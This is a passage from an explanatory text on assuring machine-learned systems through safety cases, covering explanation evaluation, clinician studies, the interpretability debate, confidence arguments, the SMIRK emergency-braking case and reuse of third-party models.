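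A correlation can mislead too. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and measures the change in the explanation map as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map that turned into its exact opposite would count as unchanged. A safety case should give at least two measures, one of which compares the most important areas directly.

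*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. A program that used the model's weights to generate a random pattern would pass easily but explain nothing. Tests can also conflict. In *qZACH-ViT*, two methods did well when the researchers altered parts of the picture, but their maps had almost the same cosine similarity after randomisation, so the paper treats their good scores with caution.

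### Whether people catch more errors

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help anyone, so a claim that explanations help people make safer decisions needs evidence from people making those decisions. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and it is mixed.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy was 82.5% at first, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanations, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect. If every change turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, the net gain was 38% of the changes (69% minus 31%), so a gain of 0.8 points means that the neurosurgeons changed only about 2% of their answers because of the maps.

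Explanations helped dermatologists more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The average of their recall and specificity rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% when explanations were added, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.013). But of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. A hospital can expect a benefit on average, though it should still check whether particular doctors do worse.

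These averages combine cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong, and a safety case depends heavily on the latter. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) recounts a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which over 1,500 people took part and those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the model's decisions, even wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed to protect the clinicians from the model's bad advice, but the figure doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm, because it combines their effect with that of the advice.

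There is also evidence that explanations help. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations. With explanations, the clinicians were better overall at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones.

Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for such a study. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians reported that three types of explanation all increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people judged claims with advice from an AI system, and although they rated its explanations as more helpful than none, the explanations made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong advice (p = 0.307). Satisfaction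 scores alone can therefore support a claim that users like the explanations, but not a claim about safety.

### Looking inside the network

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes *mechanistic interpretability* as the attempt to determine which parts of a model are responsible for particular skills or behaviours. A saliency map shows where the important pixels are in an image, whereas in a mechanistic study researchers look for the parts of the network that use those pixels, such as the internal feature maps that respond to pedestrians.

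Jia and colleagues describe two related tools. Feature visualisation searches for the picture that most strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Concept-based methods measure how much a concept chosen by people matters to an output, so a team could test whether the stop-sign detector depends more on "red" or on "octagonal".

The team can check whether a part of the network does what it seems to do by switching it off. Suppose the engineers find a group of units that respond to stop signs and replace their outputs with a constant. Recall falls from 96% to 30% on stop signs, but only from 95% to 94% on other signs (invented figures). This is good evidence that the detector uses those units to find stop signs. It still finds 30% of them, so other parts of the network can also detect some stop signs. The detector may rely on different parts in fog, so the engineers would have to repeat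 the experiment in those conditions.

At present, such findings are most useful for deciding what to test. If the same units also respond to red advertising boards, the assurance team should collect pictures of those boards and count the false detections. The results can go into the safety case as ordinary performance evidence. Using the mechanism itself as evidence of safety is much harder, because the safety case's author would have to argue that no unexamined part of the network can cause a dangerous error. A language model's written reasoning is not mechanistic evidence, because it is another output and may not match what the model computed.

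### The dispute over whether safety needs interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether a safe model has to be interpretable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on medical AI and found no consensus and no trend over time.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

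Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output correctly can give the wrong reason for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. In another of her examples, the saliency maps for a picture of a dog look essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so they can't explain why the model chose "Siberian husky".

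Rudin's argument is strong against treating a post-hoc explanation as a description of the whole model, but weaker against more limited uses. For example, the toy network in the previous section computes exactly x − 0.25 for pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6, so that formula is a perfectly faithful explanation within that range. Rudin also concludes that someone who can't trust the explanation can't trust the model, but this doesn't follow if the model has passed good tests, because the tests don't depend on the explanation. Cinà and colleagues add that every technology can fail in some ways and still be useful to people who know what those ways are, though they too would use a simple transparent model whenever possible.

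Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use because of the faults of explanations. They would rather validate models rigorously, internally and externally. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help people understand a model in general but can't justify a decision about one patient. The user often can't tell whether the explanation for that patient makes sense, and falls back on intuition.

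Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so when a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. With health records, a doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction. They also reject the choice between validation and explanation. They argue that a team should always validate a model, but that an explanation that makes no clinical sense may lead the team to discard the model before an expensive trial.

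The stop-sign detector works on images, so the objection by Ghassemi and colleagues applies to it. The detector may be using the pole even when a map highlights the sign. But an investigator has more time to experiment than a doctor at the bedside, so the map can prompt a test, such as painting out the pole to see whether the detection disappears.

### Explanations as one kind of evidence

Jia and colleagues argue that explanations can contribute evidence to a safety case but are not enough to assure safety. They illustrate this by building part of a safety case for their model, which predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Taking the patient off too early may mean urgently reinserting the breathing tube, while waiting too long adds discomfort and prolongs the risk of pneumonia.

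They use explanations for three purposes. While training the model, they had to decide whether to include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. They trained one model with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient for whom the two models' predictions differed. The model trained without the disputed group was right. They then used *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples for this patient came from the disputed group, and they excluded it.

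To check that the model relies on sensible factors, they averaged each input's importance over the whole data set. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero, and the five most important inputs, which included the patient's level of sedation, agreed with clinical evidence. To check robustness, they looked for changes to one patient's inputs that would reverse the prediction. Every set of changes they found involved at least five of the 25 inputs.

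Each piece of evidence is weaker than it may seem. A single test patient is weak evidence for excluding a whole group, especially as the hospital will still treat such patients. An input that matters little on average can matter a lot for a minority of patients. Finding three alternatives doesn't prove that no alternative needs fewer changes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the robustness result and mark that claim as unfinished in their safety case. They also say that the evidence as a whole doesn't justify using the model in a hospital.

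They accept Rudin's point that post-hoc explanations can't be completely faithful, and the criticism by Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations describe a model's behaviour without justifying it. They answer that clinicians have to supply the justification by comparing the explanation with medical knowledge. This is reasonable when the clinicians can disagree and the team records what it changed as a result. If the clinicians see the explanation only after the team has chosen the model, they may just find reasons to approve it.

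### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Jia and colleagues compared six types of model on the ventilator data. They scored each by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that the model correctly ranks a patient who is ready against one who isn't.

| Model | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
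| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.748 |

The project team chose the convolutional network, and a transparent model would have scored almost 0.1 lower. But being hard to interpret doesn't by itself make a model more accurate, since the ordinary neural network and the random forest are also hard to interpret and both did worse than logistic regression.

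Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for data with meaningful inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of method did. She also reports that a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors.

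The ventilator table doesn't refute her argument, because a single comparison on fixed data leaves out the repeated improvements she describes. Her examples also don't show that a transparent model would work on pixels. She accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but expects developers can build some forms of it into a model without losing accuracy. Cinà and colleagues think each project has to judge the trade-off for itself, so the safety case's author should report how the best transparent alternative performed.

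The comparison should also include the people who use the model. If e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that users catch and correct, and o is the share of its right answers that they wrongly overrule, then

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

| Invented model | e | c | o | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 5% | 10% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Transparent | 7% | 50% | 1% | 4.4% |
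| Transparent, with overconfident users | 7% | 50% | 2% | 5.4% |

The transparent model makes more errors but can still lead to better decisions, as long as its users don't overrule too many right answers. In the driverless vehicle, nobody checks each detection, so c and o are both zero and the detector with fewer errors is the safer choice. There, an explanation can reduce errors only by helping developers and investigators find and repair faults.

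## Judging whether the evidence supports the claims

The reviewer of the stop-sign safety case has to decide whether its test reports, proofs, logs and explanations support its claims. The hardest step to judge is usually the inference from a number the team measured to a claim about how the detector will behave on the road.

### From a measurement to a guarantee

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write this step as a formula:

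E(s) > measurement target ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > required probability

M is the model, and i is an input. G is the guarantee, for instance that the detector reports any stop sign in the frame. E is a measurement on s, a sample of inputs, such as the share of tests passed, and ρ is a probability. A is a list of assumptions, such as a clean camera lens, and the formula covers only inputs that satisfy them. In words, if the measurement on the sample beats its target, the guarantee holds with the required probability. Burton and colleagues treat the arrow as a postulate, so whoever writes the safety case has to argue for it.

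The formula applies the probability to every single input, which can't be quite right. For one fixed image, the probability is 1 or 0, so requiring "more than 95%" for every image would amount to requiring no errors at all. As in Pai's formula for the probability of failure, the probability has to cover the whole range of inputs that the vehicle meets. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a version that works:

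Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A and G ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A ≥ required probability

Here P(i) is the chance of meeting input i in use. Burton points out that nobody can fully know these chances for a system as complex as an automated vehicle, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) calls the unknown difference between the measured and the actual failure rate the "assurance gap".

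The assumptions need as much scrutiny as the measurement. Suppose the lens is clean for 96% of the signs the vehicle passes, and the detector finds 99% of those signs but only 70% of the rest (invented figures). The detector then finds 97.8% of all signs, so it meets a 98% requirement only if the safety case assumes a clean lens. That assumption is legitimate if something else in the vehicle detects a dirty lens, and the reviewer should ask for evidence that it does.

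### Four questions for the reviewer

The formula puts no condition on the sample beyond the assumptions, so a set of easy images would satisfy it. Burton and colleagues therefore add four side conditions, which a reviewer can turn into questions:

- Can the samples reveal the fault?
- Do the samples represent the conditions of use?
- Does the measure track the guarantee?
- Does the result extend to cases that nobody tested?

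The team can test whether the samples can reveal a fault by creating the fault on purpose. Suppose a test set has 1,000 signs, ten of them with the lower half hidden, and the detector finds 97.5% of all the signs. The engineers train a copy that misses every half-hidden sign. Its recall falls by at most one percentage point, to 96.5%, so it still passes a requirement of 95%. The team can't rule out that fault with this test set, so it needs a separate group of half-hidden signs with its own requirement.

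A test set full of difficult cases is not a representative sample, so it gives a poor estimate of the average failure rate. The reviewer should expect either separate results for ordinary driving or one set of results weighted by how often each condition occurs, with a source for the weights, such as a log of the weather on the vehicle's routes.

To check that the measure tracks the guarantee, the team can compare several versions of the detector on both. Suppose versions with a mean average precision of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95 miss 4, 9 and 6 signs per 1,000 on a test track. The score is then a poor predictor of missed signs, so a target of 0.90 is weak support for the guarantee. Even if the score and the miss rate were perfectly correlated, the team would still have to show that 0.90 is high enough.

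The last question is the hardest, because it includes causes of failure that nobody has thought of. A rule from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, gives a rough idea of how many remain. The chance that the next failure will have a new cause is about

causes seen exactly once ÷ failures seen so far

If the test drivers have recorded 40 failures and 12 of the causes occurred only once, there is about a 30% chance that the next failure will have a new cause. The estimate holds only if future driving is like the driving that produced the 40 failures.

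Burton and colleagues put two common kinds of evidence through the four conditions, and neither does well on all of them:

| Question | Test images | Proof that small changes to an image don't alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Can it reveal the fault? | An overall score can miss a systematic fault, and test images are poor at exposing weak robustness | Yes, for the kinds of change it covers |
| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares the biases of the training data and may lack rare cases | This depends heavily on the images the team starts from |
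| Does the measure track the guarantee? | A failure points directly to a weakness, but the test camera may differ from the vehicle's | The link between the size of the change and safety is unclear |
| Does the result extend? | Only as far as the size and spread of the data allow | Burton and colleagues found no clear method |

They conclude that existing methods for evaluating performance give evidence of only limited value for a safety case, and they recommend combining several. A combination helps most when one kind of evidence is strong where another is weak.

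### The pedestrian experiment

Burton and colleagues also ran an experiment on the first two conditions, which concern whether test data can reveal faults and are representative. Their example is a pedestrian detector that has to work when something, such as a pushchair, hides part of the person. The usual evidence is a pass rate on a test set that includes partly hidden people. Burton and colleagues wanted to know what the network was responding to when it passed.

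They trained a small network called SqueezeNet on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs. Inside such a network, a *feature map* is a grid of numbers that are high where a certain pattern appears in the picture. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers looked for feature maps that responded to the lower part of the body.
2. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower part of the pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the whole picture.
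3. They masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian and counted again.

On 383 test images from Munich, the ten selected maps were active in about 80% to 85% of cases without the mask and in 5% to 25% with it.

This is good evidence that parts of the network respond to legs, or to something that usually appears where legs are. But the researchers chose these maps because they responded to the lower body, so a fall when the lower body disappears is unsurprising. They don't report masking the upper half, or an equal area of background, for comparison, so the mask itself might have caused some of the fall.

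The results table probably also covers fewer than ten separate maps. SqueezeNet joins groups of maps and passes them on, and in the standard design three of the ten rows would be later copies of maps in other rows. In one such pair, both rows have a value of 84.63% without the mask, but with the mask one has 5% and the other 25%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

The experiment shows even less about the test set. Burton and colleagues reasonably argue that counting false positives and false negatives would not have shown what caused each prediction, so a team should reconsider whether its test data can reveal faults related to hidden body parts. But they don't report how many pedestrians the network still detected after the masking, or how many people with hidden legs were already in the test set. A network can have some maps for legs and others for heads, and detect a person from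 either.

A reviewer can respond to such a finding by asking for a further test. For the pedestrian detector, the team would measure recall with the legs hidden, with the head hidden and with nothing hidden. If recall is 95% in all three cases, the leg maps are harmless. If it drops to 60% with the legs hidden, the team has found a serious fault that a single score for "partly hidden" people was too coarse to show.

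### SMIRK under review

Few safety cases for machine-learned components are open to outside review. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes an exception, the safety case for a simulated emergency braking system. The developers published the argument, code, test protocols and 185 gigabytes of images. They produced all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS asks for, and believe theirs is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not invent it.

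SMIRK is deliberately restricted to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. A radar finds an object, a camera model classifies it as a pedestrian or not, and an anomaly detector rejects anything unlike the training data. The requirements cover accuracy, missed pedestrians, false detections, position errors and speed. The model must also identify pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance.

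The separation of the data is careful. One company led the development of the model and another led the verification. The developers kept frames from the same video together when they split training from validation data, and they gave each data set its own human figures from the simulator's catalogue:

| Data set | Human figures |
|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes |
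| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker |

The final model was therefore tested on people who were not in its training data, which is a much better test than using new images of the people it was trained on. However, the 208,884 verification images show only three people. They come from 1,848 scripted walks, plus 40 runs with simple shapes such as cubes. The results are precise for those three people but give little evidence of how the model would perform on others.

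The published conclusion of the independent verification is that SMIRK meets every requirement. These are the main results on the verification data, with the anomaly detector switched on:

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
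| Position error within 80 metres | At most 50 cm | Median 1.0 cm, largest 12.8 cm |

The 94.4% slightly understates SMIRK's performance, because the testers divided the correct detections by all the images, including those without a pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96%. A reviewer should always check what the denominator of a percentage includes.

The anomaly detector causes a more serious problem. Without it, the model missed 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and with it 3.2%. The results for each figure, over about 69,300 images apiece, show where the extra misses came from:

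| Figure | Misses, model alone | Misses with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The paper calls children "the most troublesome slice of data" and shows that SMIRK meets the limits for them. But nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed 2,927 pedestrians. Of those misses, 249 were of the child and at most 87 were of the woman, so at least 2,591 were of the construction worker.

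If the man in work clothes appears within 50 metres about as often as the child does, in roughly 30,700 images, SMIRK misses him in more than 8% of them, above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate of 3.2% meets the limit only because the other two figures are easy to detect. Since SMIRK must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, a reviewer has good grounds to reject the claim that it meets every requirement. SMIRK likely misses him because his clothes look unlike anything in the training data, which is the kind of difference an anomaly detector is designed to detect.

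SMIRK's design could make this worse, because once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter. A single wrong rejection can therefore prevent braking, even if the camera model recognises the person in every other frame.

The system tests are somewhat reassuring, because SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker. But four successes out of four are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 53%. Another four scenarios used the man in business clothes, whom the model had seen in training.

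The simulator also differs from real roads in ways that weaken the evidence. The training and verification images come from the same simulator, which shows only scripted objects, so the model has been trained and tested on almost none of the bins, bushes and animals that might look like a person. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the simple shapes share another. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators. The developers acknowledge these limits and stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

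They also disclose a problem that few published cases mention. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most traces of which partner had contributed what. A reviewer would need those traces to confirm that the verification team was independent.

SMIRK is still a good example of why developers should publish safety cases. Anyone can find the problem with the construction worker by subtracting figures in the published tables. If the developers had reported only the overall results, nobody outside the project could have found it.

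### Putting a number on confidence

After such a review, a manager may reasonably want to know how confident the reviewer is, preferably as a percentage. Rushby (2017) gives the example of DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical software (Level A) and only 26 for Level D. Level D must give less assurance, but nobody can say how much less without some measure of confidence.

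Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate such a number. Some use *Bayesian networks*, which combine the probabilities of connected statements. Others use *Dempster–Shafer theory*, in which an assessor divides a total of 1 among belief in a claim, belief in its opposite and "don't know". In both, people assign values to the evidence and the smaller claims, and a program combines them into a value for the top claim.

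The way the values combine can matter more than the values themselves. Suppose the top claim holds only if ten smaller claims all hold, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each:

| How the doubts are related | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|
| All ten claims would fail together | 95% |
| The claims fail independently | 60% |
| No two claims would ever fail together | 50% |

To choose between 50% and 95%, the reviewer would have to know how the doubts are related. In a safety case for a machine-learned model, many doubts have a common source. For example, a wrong description of the roads would undermine the requirements, the training data and the test data at once. Averaging the reviewer's confidence in each claim would be worse. If the reviewer is 99% sure of nine claims and 10% sure of the tenth, the average is about 90%, although the top claim is probably false.

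In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents usually offered an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, rather than testing their techniques with controlled experiments or historical studies. Graydon and Holloway found that the techniques could also give implausible answers. They concluded, as quoted in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), that the methods "require further validation" before anyone should recommend them for decisions about critical systems.

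Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, expect that the criticisms do not apply to its way of calculating confidence. When nobody knows how the doubts are related, one way to avoid the worst errors is to calculate the whole range, such as 50% to 95% in the table. This addresses the complaint that a calculation gives absurd results, but not the complaint about missing evidence, because a sound calculation still needs sound inputs. Burton and Herd say that numerical methods in general need reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, but that those values are themselves uncertain and subjective.

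Researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving several teams of reviewers the same 40 safety cases, half with a planted fault, and checking whether the calculated confidence is lower for the faulty ones and whether the teams agree. Until someone tests a method this way, its percentage summarises the reviewers' opinions. Practitioners seem to share the doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites structured interviews with 19 of them and reports scepticism about existing ways to quantify confidence.

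Burton and Herd suggest a more modest use of numbers, based on a scale of uncertainty from economics. For the stop-sign detector, it might work like this:

| What the reviewer is unsure about | Example | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | The detector misses some signs and finds others | A failure rate |
| Precision of the estimate | The team tested only 175 signs | A confidence interval |
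| Completeness of the evidence | The 175 signs may not represent British roads | Mostly judgement, perhaps with a rough probability |
| Understanding of the situation | The list of weather conditions may lack something important | Judgement |

Numbers are trustworthy in the top two rows and become less so with each row below. A reviewer can report recall as "at least 98.3%, with 95% confidence" and describe the other doubts in words. Multiplying all the doubts into one percentage would hide which ones come from measurements and which from opinion.

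### Recording doubts

The alternative to scoring the argument is to look for reasons to doubt it, called *defeaters*. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the safety case should record the defeaters people raised and how the team dealt with each, and that reviewers should use this record when they assess confidence.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe two kinds of defeater in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the stop-sign detector missed 40% of faded signs. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it is false. For example, if the same program drew the rain in both the training and test images, the detector may still work in real rain, but the test is no longer good evidence that it does. The experiment with the masked pedestrians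 produced an undercutting defeater for the test set.

The team can handle a doubt in a few steps:

1. Write the doubt as a claim that could be true or false, such as "the detector misses most faded signs".
2. Look for evidence in favour of it, and build a small argument for it if there is any.
3. If the doubt turns out to be right, change the detector, the evidence or the claim. If it is wrong, attach the evidence against it. If nobody can settle it, record what risk remains and who accepted it.
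4. Leave the entry in the safety case, so that the next reviewer can reopen it.

A log for SMIRK could include these entries:

| Doubt | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK misses the construction worker too often within 50 metres | Rebutting | Retrain the anomaly detector on more kinds of clothing, then test it on new figures |
| The pass limit for short sequences of images is looser in the test report than in the requirement | Rebutting | Justify the looser limit from the hazard, or meet the stricter one |
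| Three figures can't represent all pedestrians | Undercutting | Test many more figures, or claim less |
| One simulator produced both the training and the verification images | Undercutting | Repeat the tests in a second simulator and on a test track |

The log is more useful than a score because each entry leads to some work. It also prevents many small successes from outweighing one serious failure. If the developers had closed 49 of 50 doubts, a score of 98% would sound excellent even though the one still open might be the doubt about the construction worker.

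A list of doubts about a safety case is limited to those that somebody raised. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts the doubts in publicly available safety cases into types, which a reviewer can use as a checklist. Nobody had tested the taxonomy with users when the paper came out. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard card for describing and managing each doubt. These aids help reviewers remember familiar problems but are less useful for finding new ones.

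The team also has to decide when to stop looking for doubts. The criterion in Assurance 2.0 is *indefeasibility*, which means that the reviewers have searched thoroughly and can't think of any credible new information that would change the decision, though this is still a judgement. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence from defeaters "very much a research topic". They expect that the assessment will often be qualitative, with the team dealing with doubts until none seems significant and then describing its confidence as "adequate".

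Assurance 2.0 includes both approaches, so they are less opposed than the dispute suggests. Its developers hold that no single attribute or measurement can express confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). The most serious doubts about a machine-learned model tend to be about what the data left out, so it makes sense to start with the log. A percentage may then help to compare two versions of the same case, if the same people scored both.

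### Whether safety cases make systems safer

All this work is worthwhile only if safety cases lead to safer systems or better decisions. They are widely used, and railway and car standards also require them, but this doesn't show that they help, because a regulator can require a document that does little good.

Comparing accident rates before and after an industry adopts safety cases is difficult, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has two a year and safety cases halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, researchers would need roughly 20 years of records from before the adoption and 20 from after. Over those 40 years the technology, the traffic and the other regulations would have changed, and any of these could explain the difference.

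Whoever writes a safety case has to argue that the system is safe, which encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook the rest. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias, and that the bias seriously affects how much confidence the case deserves.

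SMIRK's results may contain an example. When the verification results showed slightly lower accuracy for children, the developers analysed the results for children in depth and confirmed that they were within the limits. They report no similar analysis for the construction worker, although SMIRK missed that figure most often at close range. This could equally be an oversight, but someone trying to find a failure would probably have checked every row.

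Assurance 2.0 tries to reduce the bias by asking people to search for defeaters and write *counter-cases*, which argue that the system is not safe. This is sensible, because someone assigned to find a failure has no reason to stop at the first reassuring figure. But a developer who has spent two years on the detector may write a weak counter-case, so it should be written by someone outside the team who has access to the raw results and enough time to use them.

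Researchers could plant known faults in a set of safety cases, ask some reviewers to check each case and others to write a counter-case, and compare how many of the faults each group finds. This would be much quicker than testing how each kind of review affects accidents. A company can test its own reviewers on a small scale by planting a fault or two before a review. If they miss a planted fault, their approval is weaker evidence that the rest of the safety case is sound.

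## Making the argument for a model trained by someone else

The stop-sign developers started from a network that another company had trained for an autonomous truck. Suppose they have its weights, but not its development log, its training images or any record of failed runs. Their account of their own training then covers only the last part of the detector's history.

### Adapting the truck network

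In an image network, the early layers extract features, such as edges and shapes, and the final layers use them to identify what the picture shows. Ashmore and colleagues describe two ways to reuse such a network. A team can keep the feature layers and train only new final layers, or it can continue training from all the old weights.

Keeping the feature layers fixed limits what the new model can learn. If φ is the fixed layers and g is the new ones, the model computes g(φ(x)). When φ(x₁) = φ(x₂) for two pictures, the model gives both the same answer, whatever g is. For example, if the truck company varied the colours in its training images so heavily that the features no longer reflect colour, the detector can't learn to tell a red disc from a blue one, however long the team trains the final layers. Training every layer could remove the fault, but only if the new images expose it. A fault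 that appears only in snow will probably survive if none of the new images show snow.

Some faults may be deliberate. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a *backdoor*, a pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. Ashmore and colleagues list two related open problems: detecting backdoors in data and ensuring that an existing model has no faults.

The table goes through the claims in Picardi and colleagues' example again, this time for the adapted network.

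| Claim | What the team can show by itself | What it needs from the truck company |
|---|---|---|
| The measures suit the requirement | All of it | Nothing |
| Training and hyperparameter selection ensure performance | Its own search and log | The original log and settings |
| The model reaches the required values | All of it, if the test images are new | A way to check for shared images |
| Training ensures robustness | The effect of its own training | The original log |
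| Augmentation has improved robustness | The effect of its own augmentation | Scores with and without the original augmentation |
| The developers have identified weak situations | Those that its own tests reveal | A list of known failures |
| The interpretability requirements are correct | All of it | Nothing |
| Training ensures enough transparency | Little, because it inherited the design | The reasons for the design |
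| An evaluation shows that people can use the explanations | All of it, if it has the weights | Nothing |

If the truck company provides nothing, the author can't support any claim about what the original training ensured, and should remove those claims rather than cite the log of the adaptation as evidence for them. Claims that rest on measurements can stay. Ashmore and colleagues say that companies often treat the hyperparameters of proprietary models as confidential, so even a cooperative supplier may withhold some records.

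Better testing can make up for some of the missing records. In the earlier invented example, a model that passed its test had a 95% chance of being good if a careful team had made it, and a 76% chance if a careless team had. If the truck company is equally likely to be careful or careless, the chance that its model is good is 60% before the test and 88% after a pass. Reaching 95% would require a test that passes only 7.5% of bad models instead of 20%.

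The test images need particular care because the truck company may have trained its model on the same public street photographs. The company could give the team a digital fingerprint of each training image, so the team could check for matches without seeing the images. But exact fingerprints don't match cropped or recompressed copies, so filming new junctions is safer.

Ashmore and colleagues say that a team may be able to reuse evidence about the original model if the assumptions behind it also hold for the new use. The truck company's results in rain, for example, may assume a camera 2.5 metres above the road behind a large wiper. Nobody has a good general measure of how similar two settings are, so the team has to check each assumption. One direct check is to run the unmodified truck network on pictures from the car. If the truck company reported 97% recall in rain but the network reaches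 only 88% on the car's pictures, the team can't reuse the old evidence.

### Why the pattern doesn't fit a general-purpose model

A *large language model* is a network that developers train on huge amounts of text and train further to follow written instructions, called *prompts*. Customers often use it over the internet without receiving its weights. This leaves them worse off than the stop-sign team, which can inspect and retrain the network it inherited.

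Paterson and colleagues leave such models outside the main concern of AMLAS, and three of the assumptions behind the method fail for them:

- *One task.* A safety requirement comes from a hazard, and a hazard depends on what the system does. The supplier of a model that writes recipes, legal letters and software has no single system to analyse.
- *Inputs that someone can describe.* The stop-sign requirement lists six features with stated ranges. No similar list covers everything people may type, and in a long task the input also includes web pages and the model's own earlier output.
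- *One correct output.* A picture either contains a stop sign or doesn't, but a request for advice has many acceptable answers and even more bad ones. Testers can't label them all in advance.

A customer can restore all three by using the model for one narrow job. For example, the vehicle's operator might use a language model to search thousands of passenger complaints and flag those that describe a missed stop sign. The inputs are complaints in English of up to 2,000 characters, and each one either describes a missed sign or doesn't. If the model must flag at least 98% of those that do, the operator can test it the same way as the detector, by checking that it misses none of 149 independent complaints that describe a missed sign.

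The operator can therefore support a performance claim about its complaint reader, even though nobody could support that claim about the model in general. The evidence applies to one version of the model and one prompt, so the operator should ask the supplier to keep that version available and to give enough notice of its withdrawal for the operator to run a new test.

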